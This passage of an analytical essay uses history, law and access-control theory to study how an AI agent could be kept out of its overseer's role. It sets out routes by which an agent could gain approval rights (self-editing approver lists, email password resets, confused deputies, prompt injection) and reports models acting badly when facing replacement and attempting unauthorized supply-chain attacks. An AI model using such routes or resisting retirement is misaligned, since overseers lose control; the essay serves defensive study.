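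Colombia's Constitutional Court was the only court to stop an attempt to evade term limits, and courts played some part in 30% of the successful attempts. Popular resistance stopped most of the attempts that failed. In Burkina Faso and Paraguay, protesters set fire to the national legislature. Term limits, like the bars on eunuchs and janissaries, depend on people willing to enforce them.

### Placeholder presidents

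A president can obey a term limit and still try to keep power by installing a successor he can control. Vladimir Putin did this in 2008, after two consecutive terms. He backed Dmitry Medvedev, who had never run for office, and became prime minister. Observers thought Putin had more influence than Medvedev. Putin returned to the presidency in 2012.

Other leaders have found it harder to install a successor they could control. Daniel arap Moi, who had to leave Kenya's presidency in 2002, chose the inexperienced Uhuru Kenyatta because he thought Kenyatta could "be guided". Senior members of Moi's party, who had wanted the job themselves, left and helped the opposition win. Kenyatta did become president in 2013, but by then he was no longer Moi's ally.

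Versteeg and colleagues count six such attempts in one place and five in another, but two successes in both. The second success is Azerbaijan, where Heydar Aliyev's son took over in 2003. Aliyev was very ill and died within two months, so he can hardly have controlled the government through his son for long. That leaves Putin as the only clear case. A retired president depends on the loyalty of a successor who now holds all the powers of the office and soon has little reason to keep taking orders.

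Guatemala's constitution is meant to prevent this by barring a president's close relatives from running to succeed him. In 2011 President Álvaro Colom's wife, Sandra Torres, announced that she would run and that the couple were divorcing. The Supreme Court barred her anyway, because the divorce was plainly a way around the rule. A ban on relatives is easy to apply, but it would not have stopped Putin from handing the presidency to Medvedev, who was not related to him.

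### The last term

A politician who can't run again has less reason to please voters. Besley and Case (1995), in *Does electoral accountability affect economic policy choices*, tested this by comparing the policies of American governors who could run again with those of governors who had reached their term limit, from 1950 to 1986. Taxes and spending changed when a governor could not run again, but only if the governor was a Democrat. Besley and Case also found that state income fell in those terms.

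The difference in taxes and spending faded in later decades, and Alt, Bueno de Mesquita and Rose (2011) offer an explanation in *Disentangling Accountability and Competence in Elections*. Governors in their last term have less incentive to work hard, but a governor in a second term has also won re-election and learned the job, so he is probably more competent than a newcomer. Alt and his co-authors separated the two effects by comparing governors in the same term who could and could not run again, and then governors under the same limit who were in different terms. The effects were about equally large, so a limit that lets a governor serve twice may do voters little harm overall.

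Evidence from Brazil measures dishonesty more directly. *Electoral Accountability and Corruption* (Ferraz and Finan 2010, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2011) uses audits of 496 municipalities that the federal government had picked by public lottery. Teams of ten to fifteen auditors spent about a week in each place, checking accounts, inspecting building works and talking to residents. The auditors found fake companies, inflated invoices and goods that never arrived. Ferraz and Finan calculated the share of audited money involved.

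They expected some corrupt mayors to behave in their first term to win a second. Suppose a second term is worth 70 to such a mayor, or 63 after discounting for the wait. In his first term he turns down a corrupt deal worth 50, because taking it would make him lose the election. In his second term he accepts such a deal because he can't run again.

The audits fit this prediction. Mayors who could run again misappropriated 27% less than mayors who could not. In a town with average federal funding, the difference was about $55,000.

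Greater experience and skill at winning elections do not seem to explain why second-term mayors stole more. Ferraz and Finan still found a difference when they compared them with first-term mayors who had as much political experience, and with first-term mayors who went on to win re-election. The difference also remained when they compared towns where the sitting mayor had barely won re-election with towns where he had barely lost. It did not appear in minor mismanagement that voters were unlikely to notice, which suggests that first-term mayors were behaving well to win votes.

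Under Brazil's cooling-off rule, a second-term mayor can return after one term away, but few do. Of those in their second term from 2001 to 2004, only 12% won in 2008. A right to return does little to keep a politician honest if he doesn't expect to use it.

The difference in corruption between first-term and second-term mayors nearly disappeared in towns with local media or a public prosecutor. In towns without local media, the prospect of re-election reduced the share of stolen funds by nine percentage points. An overseer who rules out keeping an agent on should therefore watch it more closely, particularly near the end of its term.

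A term limit may also help voters to identify bad politicians. Smart and Sturm argue in *Term Limits and Electoral Accountability* that a limit makes office less valuable, so a politician has less reason to hide his real preferences to keep it. Voters then find out sooner whom they have elected and can remove the bad ones after one term. In their model, this can make a two-term limit better for voters than no limit. But the Brazilian results show that a politician with less reason to pretend also does more harm in the meantime.

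### Heirs and the risk of being deposed

Even if AI agents are barred from the overseer's role, someone has to fill it when it falls vacant. If nobody knows who comes next, the people closest to the role can take it, as the Mamluks did in Egypt after 1250.

*Delivering Stability* (Kokkonen and Sundell, 2014) describes two dangers for a ruler. If he has no clear heir, his supporters expect a struggle when he dies and may act early to be on the winning side. If he names an heir, the heir gains from the ruler's death and has the standing to organize a coup. Political scientists call this second danger the crown-prince problem. Blackstone worried that guardians would face the same temptation.

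Primogeniture, under which the eldest son inherits, reduces both dangers because everyone knows who the heir is, and he is usually young enough to wait. Suppose a king of 50, his son of 25 and his brother of 45 would each die naturally at 65. As heir, the son could wait and then reign for 25 years, but the brother would reign for only 5. A successful coup today would give the son 40 years and the brother 20. If a coup has even odds and failure means death, the expected reign is 20 years for the son and 10 for the brother. The son would therefore lose 5 years on average by attempting a coup, while the brother would gain 5.

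Kokkonen and Sundell tested this on 961 monarchs in 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. They counted a monarch as deposed if his own subjects forced him out or murdered him, or if he died in a civil war. In the elective monarchies, the voters were a small elite who mostly chose from one royal family.

| | Eldest son inherits | Election | Eldest brother inherits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monarchs | 451 | 386 | 124 |
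| Share deposed | 16% | 49% | 57% |
| Average reign in years | 21.6 | 12.4 | 9.1 |
| Average age gap to successor in years | 22.3 | 15.3 | 9.6 |

Kings who were already secure may have been the ones able to impose primogeniture. But when Kokkonen and Sundell compared reigns within the same state, the risk of deposition was still about two-thirds lower under primogeniture than under election. Only twelve states changed their succession rule, so this test rests on fairly few cases. Broadstreet's *How Medieval and Early Modern Monarchies Cheated Death* describes later research on 27 monarchies that also links primogeniture to fewer civil wars when a monarch died.

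Inheritance by brothers did worse than election, which suggests that an impatient heir is more dangerous than no clear heir. Monarchs succeeded by brothers were also about four times as likely to have lost the throne by force as those succeeded by sons. That figure is weaker evidence, because a usurper rarely lets his victim's son take the throne, so the coup partly determines who the successor is.

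Primogeniture also has a drawback. It makes the overseer safer but no better at the job, since the eldest son may be a child or incompetent. States that used it lost more monarchs to foreign enemies than other states did in the eleventh and twelfth centuries, though fewer later on.

### Named successors in modern dictatorships

Modern dictators seldom announce hereditary succession, but many have a vice president or another formal successor. Frantz and Stein (2017), in *Countering Coups*, find that dictators with succession rules face fewer coup attempts. They argue that some members of the elite gain more by waiting their turn than by plotting, so plotters have a harder time finding partners. Meng (2021), in *Winning the Game of Thrones*, adds that a good succession rule must give the successor enough power to take office peacefully.

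A successor who is content to wait also makes a coup harder for others, because they would have to defeat both him and the ruler. A deputy who is barred from succeeding does not provide this protection, because he has no inheritance to lose if someone else seizes power.

Sharman doubts that succession rules prevent coups. Using 2,400 yearly observations from 103 countries, he estimated the risk of a coup with a machine-learning model and found that dictators at greater risk were less likely to have a vice president. If dictators who are already safe are more likely to appoint successors, few coups will follow the appointments even if appointing a successor has no effect. Frantz and Stein used a statistical method meant to deal with this problem, but Sharman thinks the earlier results need retesting.

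Naming a successor also disappoints everybody else who wanted the job. When Robert Mugabe made it clear that his wife Grace would succeed him in Zimbabwe, a coup became the rival faction's only way to power, and the army removed him in 2017. Mexican presidents, who knew when they would leave office, kept several ministers in contention until the last moment, which gave the losers no time to organize. Dictators without a fixed term may find this hard to copy, because they could die before choosing anyone if they wait too long.

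Dictatorships usually survive the dictator's death. Erica Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor studied all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012. According to *When dictators die, stability reigns* (2016), the regime remained intact through the following year in 87% of cases. Members of the ruling group usually want to keep what they have, so they agree on a successor. An overseer's death is therefore less dangerous than an agent that can choose when the overseer leaves the role.

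### Killers who cannot inherit

A forfeiture rule deals with an agent who creates the vacancy on purpose. In *Riggs v. Palmer*, decided by New York's highest court in 1889, Elmer Palmer had poisoned his grandfather. The grandfather's will left Palmer most of the property, and the grandfather might have changed it. The statute on wills did not mention murderers, but the court refused to let Palmer inherit, on the principle that nobody may profit from his own crime. Two judges dissented because they thought the court was adding a punishment that the legislature had not provided.

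Unlike the English guardianship rule, a forfeiture rule lets an honest uncle look after the estate in the hope of inheriting it, as the Roman lawyers wanted.

But a court can apply the rule only if somebody proves the killing. A guardian who lets a sick child go without a doctor may never be charged. An AI agent could likewise let its overseer make a ruinous mistake that it foresaw, and it might be impossible to prove that the agent did so on purpose.

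Lawmakers who write a forfeiture rule also have to decide who inherits instead. English law used to exclude a murderer's children in some cases because their parent was still alive. Under a 2011 act, courts treat the killer as having died before the victim, so the children can now inherit. This is fairer to the children, but a man who kills to make his family rich can still achieve that aim.

### The African Union's ban on coup leaders

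The African Union has a forfeiture rule for governments. Article 25(4) of its charter on democracy and elections bars people who took part in a coup from standing in the elections that restore constitutional order. Amani Africa's *Coup d’état continues to surge* explains that the union's rules were meant to keep people from benefiting from coups.

The ban failed in Chad in May 2024, when Mahamat Déby, whom the army had installed after his father's death in 2021, ran for president and won. *Can AU's anti-coup norm survive* (Dersso, 2025) reports that the African Union's Peace and Security Council had affirmed that he was not eligible.

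The council did not even mention the ban to Gabon. General Brice Oligui Nguema had seized power there in 2023, and a council mission visited in September 2024. Amani Africa's *Review of the Political Transition in the Gabonese Republic* says the council's statement on the visit left out the ban. Oligui won the election in April 2025, and the union readmitted Gabon.

Guinea's charter for its transition to civilian rule barred members of the junta from standing in elections, according to CSIS's *Cementing Junta Rule*. In September 2025, the junta held a referendum on a new constitution that removed the bar, much as presidents elsewhere have used new constitutions to restart their terms. Official results showed nearly 89% support for the constitution, according to Africa Briefing's *AU backs Guinea's return after coup rule*. In December, Mamady Doumbouya, who had led the 2021 coup, won the presidency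 with more than 86% of the vote.

Doumbouya took office on January 17, 2026. Five days later, the African Union's Peace and Security Council congratulated him and lifted Guinea's suspension, as IACL-AIDC Blog's *Unconstitutional Change After Constitutional Breakdown* recounts. The union's observers had reported a peaceful vote. Amani Africa's *African Union's Role in Elections* criticizes such assessments for putting calm ahead of credibility.

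Guinea-Bissau's junta has not yet tested the ban, because it has not held an election. *Guinée-Bissau : l’Union africaine rejette le report des élections à 2028* (Bella, 2026) reports that the African Union has objected to delaying the election from 2026 to 2028 and demanded the restoration of political freedoms. *Guinée-Bissau : Embaló revient* (Ouitona, 2026) reports that the junta's constitution might bar Umaro Sissoco Embaló, the president the junta overthrew, from running again.

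In the worked example, a bar deterred a seizure if the agent expected the bar to fail less than half the time. An officer who looked at Chad, Gabon and Guinea would expect this bar to fail nearly always. Amani Africa thinks the union's leniency is one cause of the coups since 2020, because it has again let plotters gain what they want most, recognition as legitimate rulers. The size of this effect is unclear, since most of those coups happened before Déby's election.

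The New York court succeeded because it controlled the grandfather's property and Palmer did not. A junta already controls the country, and the African Union can only withhold membership and approval. The union also decides after the coup, when accepting the winner may look like the quickest way back to normal relations. To deter the next coup, it would have to refuse to accept the winner every time, even when refusing does nothing for the country.

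A forfeiture rule for AI agents would need someone to enforce it, as the court does. If an agent disabled its user's account, someone else would have to notice and be able to revoke the agent's access without its help.

### Sessions and retired models

A chatbot usually works in sessions, which resemble very short terms of office. The next session may begin with no memory of the last, but the same model often runs it, so the model constantly succeeds itself. Ending a session therefore limits only what can be accumulated during it. An agent that can save notes, keep passwords or schedule future tasks may pass much of its position on to the next session. The dot that remembered a television its user had bought weeks earlier was useful because it had this kind of continuity.

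For long-running work, the late 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, require an agent with broad autonomy to have a shutdown time or clear conditions for stopping. Once it stops, it must wait until a person renews its authority. This is a renewable term, and the overseer decides on each renewal. It would lose much of its value if the overseer approved every renewal based on the agent's own report.

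Developers end a model's term when they retire it, but users can pressure them to keep it available. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025 and restored it for paying customers within days because so many people complained. A model that people like may be hard to retire even if it does nothing to prolong its own use.

In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. One reason was that some models had acted badly in tests when they faced replacement. Preserving the weights makes retirement less final because Anthropic could bring a model back, so a model that cared about its future might have less reason to resist being retired, as with Dixon and Landau's presidents.

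A retiring model could still influence its replacement, much as a term-limited president can by choosing a placeholder, because developers use existing models to write training code, produce training examples and grade answers. Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, a model that helps to build another should follow the instructions it is given and the intentions behind them, should not try to preserve its own traits, and should judge its successors without special leniency. These rules work only if training has made the model follow them, so a person or a different model still needs to check its work.

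### When an AI agent's overseer is missing or compromised

An AI agent's overseer may be gone, or someone else may be using the overseer's powers. For example, thieves might copy a model's weights and run it, or an employee might train it without permission.

Anthropic's constitution says that if Claude has strong evidence that its usual oversight has been compromised, it should stop helping and become passive, but it should not deceive anyone, sabotage work, copy itself elsewhere, or resist retraining or shutdown. The same applies if Anthropic engages in extreme misconduct through its official processes. The constitution gives Anthropic the overseer's role because current laws and norms make it responsible for Claude, not because it is especially wise. It adds that a model that chose its own overseer, or chose to have none, would already be acting dangerously.

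These instructions keep the vacancy from passing to the agent and limit the harm from a false alarm. The Tang eunuch Liu Jishu declared his emperor unfit to rule and then looked for a new one. By contrast, a Claude model that wrongly concluded its overseer was illegitimate would only stop working. An attacker who fooled the model could interrupt its work but should not be able to give it new orders. In the notation used earlier, the model gains neither H nor F, because it takes no new role and still accepts shutdown.

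OpenAI's Model Spec relies more on rules about who has authority. It ranks OpenAI's own rules above instructions from businesses that build on its models, and those above the user's. Text on a web page or in a tool's output has no authority of its own, so an agent should not accept a new overseer because an email announces one. The 2025 versions also bar models from adopting goals of their own, such as avoiding shutdown or gathering resources. They bar models from appointing themselves enforcers of law or morality too, so a model that suspects its user of a crime can refuse to help but should not take charge.

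A shopping assistant can safely stop work, but an agent that runs a hospital's drug supply or a power grid could do serious damage by stopping. A thief could exploit this by arguing that people will suffer unless the agent carries on. The rules for such an agent would need to specify which tasks it should finish, how long it may continue, and which person takes over. That person should be someone the agent did not choose and should already be able to shut it down.

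## Keeping AI agents out of the overseer's role through permissions and law

An AI agent acts through computer systems that people control, so those people can build a bar into the software. A payment system can block an agent from approving its own purchase, whereas the African Union can only object when a coup leader runs for president. The hard part is making sure the agent can't change the settings that block it or get around them. Some lawmakers also want to bar AI systems by law from holding office at all.

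### Separating the buyer from the approver

Many organizations manage permissions through role-based access control. An administrator gives each role, such as "buyer" or "approver", a set of permissions and assigns accounts to roles. The administrator can also declare two roles incompatible, and the system then blocks any account from holding both. Security engineers call this separation of duty. Accountants used it long before computers by having one clerk order goods and another pay for them.

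In a looser version, an account may hold both roles but can't use them at the same time. This might suit a small firm where the manager sometimes buys things too. It doesn't suit an agent that is supposed to stay out of its overseer's role, because the agent would sometimes have the overseer's permissions.

Even the strict version restricts accounts, not whoever is using them. An agent with a buyer's account could still approve its own purchases if it learned an approver's password, or if it opened a second account and made that one an approver.

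Separation of duty also depends on conspiracy being risky. A dishonest clerk has to approach a colleague, who may report him. If copies of one AI model hold both roles, they may share blind spots and possibly aims, so the second signature adds much less protection. The approver should be a person, or at least a different model.

### Rights an agent lacks but could acquire

Suppose a company's payment system has this table of rights:

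| | Payments | List of approvers |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | request | edit |
| Manager | approve | view |

Someone let the agent edit the list of approvers so that it could keep the names up to date. The agent has no right to approve payments, so an auditor who looked only at the payments column would find no problem. But the agent can add itself to the list, and the system will then let it approve its own requests. The succession path is blocked only if no series of permitted steps leads to the right to approve payments.

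The company can close this route by removing the agent's right to edit the list. It then has to check who could restore that right, and whether the agent can act through any of those people's accounts.

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, gave this problem an exact form. Their model has a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each thing that somebody might want to use. Every cell lists rights. A fixed set of commands can change the table, and each command first checks that certain rights are present. In the payment system, one of the commands would be:

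- if x has "edit" on the list of approvers, give y "approve" on payments.

The agent can run this command with itself as both x and y.

In one of the paper's own examples, the system's commands bar one user from becoming the owner of another's file. Sam creates a file called Code, which makes him its owner, and lets Joe run it. An owner can let other people read, change or run a file, but no command transfers ownership. Joe can therefore never own Code, even if Sam wants him to, as long as nobody changes the commands.

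### Why no test works for every system

Harrison and colleagues call a system safe for a given right if no series of commands can put that right in a cell that lacked it. They proved that no method can decide, for every possible system, whether it is safe.

The proof uses a table of rights to simulate a computer. Each row stands for one cell of the computer's memory, and the rights in that row record what the cell contains. The commands carry out the steps of a program and add a row whenever the program needs more memory. One particular right appears in the table only if the program reaches its final state. Alan Turing's work in the 1930s had shown that no method can tell, for every program, whether it will reach that state, so no method can tell in every case whether the right will appear.

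People can still prove that a particular system is safe, as with Sam's file. Harrison and colleagues also found a method for checking any system in which each command makes only one change, though they admitted that such systems are unrealistic. Tripunitara and Li later corrected an error in the analysis of how hard these simple systems are to check, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, but the error does not affect the main result.

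If nobody can add rows to the table, the question can always be answered, but answering it may take impractically long. An agent adds a row whenever it starts another agent, so a company that wants to prove that its agents are barred from the overseer's role has a reason to restrict this ability.

The definition of safety must also be adjusted to be usable. A manager who may appoint approvers can always appoint a new one, so almost every useful system would count as unsafe. Harrison and colleagues suggest excluding from the analysis the people whom the owner trusts not to pass the right on. That is sensible for a file system, but an AI agent might gain the right by persuading those people, and a safety proof that excludes them can't rule this out.

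### Take and grant

In the same year, according to the textbook chapter *Foundational Results*, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a system in which the safety question has a quick answer. Their take-grant model draws rights as arrows between users, programs and files, and allows only four kinds of change:

- **Take:** if A has a "take" right over B, A can copy any right that B holds.
- **Grant:** if A has a "grant" right over B, A can give B any right that A holds.
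- **Create:** A can create a new account or file, with any rights over it.
- **Remove:** A can give up rights that it holds.

Bishop explains in *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model* that a computer can decide whether one user could ever acquire a particular right, and that the time needed is proportional to the size of the diagram, even if users can create any number of new accounts. If a company's real system obeys the four rules, doubling its accounts and permissions would only about double the wait for an answer.

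In *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, Snyder (1980) studied how someone might acquire a right that none of its original holders granted. He proved that a user can steal a right this way if and only if the user can get a "take" right over someone who has it.

Suppose a manager gives an agent access to her email to sort her messages, and the payment system sends password-reset links to the same inbox. The agent can reset her password, take over her payment account and approve payments, although she never gave it permission to approve anything. In one of Snyder's examples, the owner of a right likewise helps a thief by granting something else, and Snyder remarks that the owner might have been duped.

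Giving the overseer rights over the agent, but the agent none over her, offers little protection if she cooperates with it. Suppose a manager can take any right the agent holds. The agent creates a shared folder, and she takes the right to put things in it. If she then puts her approval right in the folder, the agent can pick it up.

Snyder also worked out the smallest number of users who must act for a right to pass from one user to another, which he calls the amount of conspiracy. An overseer could use this number to find weak spots, since a right is safer if four users must cooperate to leak it than if one can leak it alone. The number overstates the protection if one AI model runs three of the four accounts.

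Another way to keep the problem manageable is to prevent authority from growing as users pass it on. Bishop describes systems in which a new account never has more rights than the account that created it, so an agent that can't approve payments can't create a helper with that right. The designers must also rule out loops, in which one type of account creates a second type that can create the first. With both restrictions, a computer can always decide whether the system is safe.

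### The confused deputy

An agent can also benefit from a right without acquiring it. In 1988 the programmer Norm Hardy described a compiler, a program that turns source code into software, that had permission to write to the folder where a company kept its billing records. A user without that permission told the compiler to save output under the name of the billing file, and the compiler overwrote the bills. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it had used its own authority for somebody else's purpose. The user didn't need any change to the table of rights to do this.

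An AI agent can be the deputy. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) warn that outsiders can trick an agent into misusing valid credentials. Language models make this easier because, as Syed and colleagues explain, they don't reliably separate trusted instructions from other text. For example, an agent might read an email for its user and treat a sentence in it as an order. Syed and colleagues cite a test with 1,054 cases in which such attacks succeeded about a quarter of the time against an agent built on GPT-4, now an old model. A stranger who can give the agent orders this way has part of the overseer's role, although the user never granted it.

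An agent could also exploit a deputy, a program that has permissions the agent lacks. Suppose that our purchasing agent can't approve payments, but a program in the accounts department approves any invoice with a valid order number. The agent can then get any invoice approved by including such a number. It still has no right to approve payments itself, but the bar no longer limits its spending. To prevent this, the accounts program would have to check the original requester's permissions rather than rely on its own.

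### Proposals for authorizing AI agents

Tomašev and colleagues want authority to shrink at every step, with an agent that delegates part of a task handing over only the permissions needed for that part. If a user lets a travel agent spend $2,000 on a trip, the travel agent could let a hotel-booking agent spend $600 of it on one hotel, and the booking agent could never pass on more than $600. They add that "meta-permissions" may be necessary to control which rights an agent can grant to others. These would address the problem with the list of approvers, because an agent allowed to do a job would no longer automatically be allowed to decide who else may do it.

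One proposal for dangerous work is to grant permissions that last only as long as the task and, where appropriate, require a person's approval. If an agent starts behaving suspiciously, the system should cancel its permissions and those of every agent further down the chain.

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) requires each agent's authority to stay within the authority of whoever delegated to it. It defines that authority independently of the agent's own decision-making, because an agent that could interpret its own limits might find a way around them. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) describes a digital credential that names both the agent and the human owner who issued it. The credential expires on a set date, and the system can revoke it sooner.

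*Overlaying Governance* (2026) argues that existing standards are not enough for agents that delegate to one another. These standards include OAuth 2.0, which many apps use when they ask to access your account. The paper treats delegation as a contract rather than a token that records the user's consent, and it adds new limits on top of an organization's existing rules so that nobody has to rewrite them.

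In the DeepMind framework, Tomašev and colleagues would let an agent earn more freedom through a good reputation, which is hard to reconcile with barring it from the overseer's role. A new agent would face spending caps and mandatory oversight, while a trusted one would work with minimal intervention. This rewards good work, but the agent could grow more dangerous with each success, like Shih and colleagues' lieutenants. Tomašev and colleagues also point out that an agent could inflate its reputation by accepting only easy tasks. A company using this system would need to cap the freedom an agent could earn, so that no reputation would give it approval rights or the right to change permissions.

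Standards for all this are at an early stage. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), that consists partly of questions. The questions include how to give an agent only the permissions it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will need, how an agent can prove its authority for a particular action, and how to link its actions to the person who authorized them.

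NIST plans to build a working example from commercial products and publish a guide to it. The project will start with agents inside organizations and leave outside agents from untrusted sources for later. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the announcement for *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a November conference talk by one of the paper's authors on NIST's next steps.

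### When the agent can break the software

These methods all assume that the computer enforces its rules correctly. Bishop calls an abstract model safe if its rules never let a right pass to the wrong user. A real system is secure only if the model is safe and the software implements it without mistakes. An agent that exploits a mistake in the software can bypass the rules, even if no command would give it the right.

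Recent tests suggest that very capable agents can often find such mistakes. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, describes a simulated company network called Zero Energy, the hardest that this government research body has used. The two OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every completed run, while an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. According to the institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the network's design had passed a security review and nobody had deliberately planted a way in.

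Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the model succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, and that the quickest took a little over five hours and about $50 of computing. The conditions favored the models because the testers had switched off their safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The result doesn't show that the public version could break into a real company, but it makes it risky to assume that a careful design will keep such a model out.

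A bar on taking the overseer's role would hardly deter an agent that can break into the permission system whenever it tries, because the agent would expect the bar to fail almost always. The agent might also be able to test the software quietly first, avoiding the risk that deters a human plotter.

The AI Security Institute has disclosed that, during a routine test in 2026, AI agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". It later investigated why one model, Mythos 5, had attempted an unauthorized supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software or services that other people depend on. In simulations, the institute found that GPT-6 Astra attempted such attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. These findings show that some agents exceed their authority, which is enough to defeat a bar that works only if agents respect it. The agents may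 not have wanted their overseers' role, since an agent working on a hacking task may simply go too far.

A software bar therefore needs safeguards outside the software the agent can reach. The overseer could keep the power to cancel permissions on a separate system, or require a physical key that a person holds. The same hacking skills can help the overseer. The institute has used advanced models to look for faulty settings on its own research platform, and a company could do the same before giving an agent an account.

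### Laws against AI personhood and AI officers

A legal bar lets courts, banks and public registries treat what an agent does as invalid, though it doesn't physically stop the agent from doing it. If an agent broke into a company's records and listed itself as a director, a court could order the company to ignore the entry, much as the New York court refused to let Elmer Palmer inherit.

At least three American states already deny AI systems legal personhood, the status that lets a human or a company own property and make contracts. Idaho passed its statute in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. All three statutes also deny personhood to animals and inanimate objects.

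Newer bills would explicitly bar AI systems from company posts. Ohio's House Bill 469 would declare AI systems nonsentient and, according to the Ohio Legislative Service Commission, prevent them from being legal persons, spouses, officers, directors or managers. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* defines AI broadly enough to include any software that can simulate humanlike learning or problem solving. Its sponsor, Representative Thaddeus Claggett, told reporters that he wanted to keep humans in control of machines, according to Fox News. The bill was still in committee in April 2026, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* page, and will lapse if it doesn't pass before the legislative session ends in December.

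Missouri legislators have tried at least twice to bar AI systems from serving as officers, directors or managers of any legal entity. The Missouri House of Representatives published a summary of an "AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act" in 2025. Legislators introduced a nearly identical bill for the 2026 session, which suggests that the first one did not pass.

Company law already does some of this. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, requires every director to be a natural person (a human being). The rule does not cover officers, so a ban like Ohio's would extend the protection to them.

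A rule that bars an AI agent from holding a title can still leave it able to exercise the power that goes with the title. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that software could control a limited liability company without being a legal person. The founder would write an operating agreement that required the company to do whatever the software decided, and then withdraw, leaving the company with no human members. Other scholars doubt that this would work, because many states dissolve a company that stays without members. But the founder could avoid that problem by leaving one human member who had agreed to follow the software's decisions.

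### An AI minister and AI board members

Some governments and companies have tried to do what the American bills would forbid. In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI system named Diella would be the minister for public procurement, the buying of goods and services for the state. Rama said Diella would make public tenders free of corruption. The system had previously helped citizens obtain documents on a government website.

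Albania's constitution does not provide for a non-human minister, and the president did not appoint Diella as a minister. His decree made Rama responsible for creating and running the virtual minister, so Rama legally held the power and Diella was a tool of his office. In practice, the people who choose Diella's instructions and data could also hold considerable power, as could any officials able to overrule its recommendations. If nobody ever overruled the recommendations, Diella would be deciding who won state contracts without the legal authority to do so.

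In 2014 a Hong Kong investment firm, Deep Knowledge Ventures, similarly said that it had given a board seat to VITAL, a program that analyzed biotechnology companies. The law did not recognize VITAL as a director, so the firm treated it as an observer with no legal vote. But the directors also agreed not to make an investment unless VITAL supported it, which gave it a veto that most directors don't have.

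In 2024 the International Holding Company in Abu Dhabi appointed a non-voting AI observer to advise its board. In October 2025 Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund announced an AI board member that could vote. The advice may matter more than the vote. One vote on a board of seven decides the outcome only when the other six members split evenly, but an adviser that prepares the figures for every meeting can influence all six.

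### A human who follows the AI's advice

An agent can gain indirect control of the overseer's role if the human who holds it approves the agent's recommendations regardless of their merit, as some Tang eunuchs held power through their emperors. Constant agreement doesn't prove that this has happened, because a manager who approves 500 recommendations in a row may have checked each one and found it sound, or may have checked none. The difference shows only when a recommendation is bad, so a company could add a few deliberately flawed requests to her queue and count how many she rejects.

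An overseer may have the right to refuse requests but be unable to use it well, either because she has too little time or because she depends on the agent for the facts she would need to disagree with it. If she receives 240 requests in an eight-hour day, she has two minutes for each.

Tomašev and colleagues warn that people in long chains of delegation may keep "nominal authority" without meaningful control. They borrow the term "moral crumple zone" for a human whose main function is to take the blame when an automated system fails. They propose making approval harder when the stakes or uncertainty are high, for instance by requiring the overseer to write down a reason. They would keep approval easy for routine tasks, because a person who receives too many warnings stops reading them.

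In British company law, a shadow director is a person who holds no office but whose instructions the directors are accustomed to follow. The law imposes some of a director's duties on shadow directors, but giving professional advice does not by itself make someone one. The concept fits an AI adviser fairly well, except that a shadow director has to be a legal person. A law that denies AI systems personhood therefore keeps them out of this category, and the human directors remain responsible for what they approve. This gives the directors a strong reason to check the AI's advice, but they can do so only if they have the time and information.

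## Limiting what an AI agent is able to do

An AI agent that isn't allowed to approve its own purchases may still be able to do its manager's job if it gets her password. A simpler program that compares prices and fills in order forms couldn't do her job even with the password, because it can't judge a supplier, plan a budget or explain a decision to her boss.

Capability restriction aims for the second kind of safety, which survives a stolen password or a bug in the permission system. It also affects more of the agent's payoffs than a rule does. Like a rule, it lowers H, the value of holding the overseer's role, in this case because the role is of little use to an agent that can't do the work. Such an agent may also be worse at gaining control indirectly. In the worked example, indirect control was worth 18. If weaker persuasion skills cut the agent's chance of success from 0.6 to 0.3, trying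 would be worth 0.3 × 50 − 0.7 × 30 = −6, and the agent would stay loyal.

Limiting an agent's abilities deters it from taking its overseer's role only if it knows its limits. An agent that overrates itself may try anyway, and it can do a lot of damage with powers it doesn't know how to use. The restriction may also make the agent worse at its job, just as weak rulers who chose mediocre viziers got poorer service.

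### Controlling options and controlling motives

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes between controlling an AI's options and controlling its motives. In his account, an AI goes rogue if it prefers its best rogue option to its best option for behaving well. That preference depends on the AI's options, such as how likely a takeover is to succeed and what the AI gets by cooperating. It also depends on the AI's motives: how much it wants power, how strongly it objects to the means of getting it, and how much it dislikes failure.

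Barring an agent from the overseer's role is a form of option control, because it removes one way of satisfying the agent's ambitions without changing the ambitions themselves. Raising L, the value of staying loyal, is also option control. An overseer can also restrict rogue options by changing the agent's environment, for example with permissions, or by limiting the agent's capabilities.

Carlsmith thinks the main difficulty is that advanced AI systems might use strategies that people couldn't have thought of, or couldn't recognize as dangerous while they were happening. Whoever sets an agent's permissions has to anticipate what it might try. Restricting the agent's capabilities makes this easier, provided the agent isn't clever enough to surprise its overseer.

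But Carlsmith points out that restricting capabilities can't solve the problem for a full superintelligence. By definition, such a system is vastly better than people at every cognitive task, so it has the abilities its developer would want to withhold. He still values the method for weaker systems, which might do much of the work of making stronger ones safe. He argues that developers will probably also need a mature science of controlling AI motives by the time anyone builds a superintelligence.

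### Boxes, tools and services

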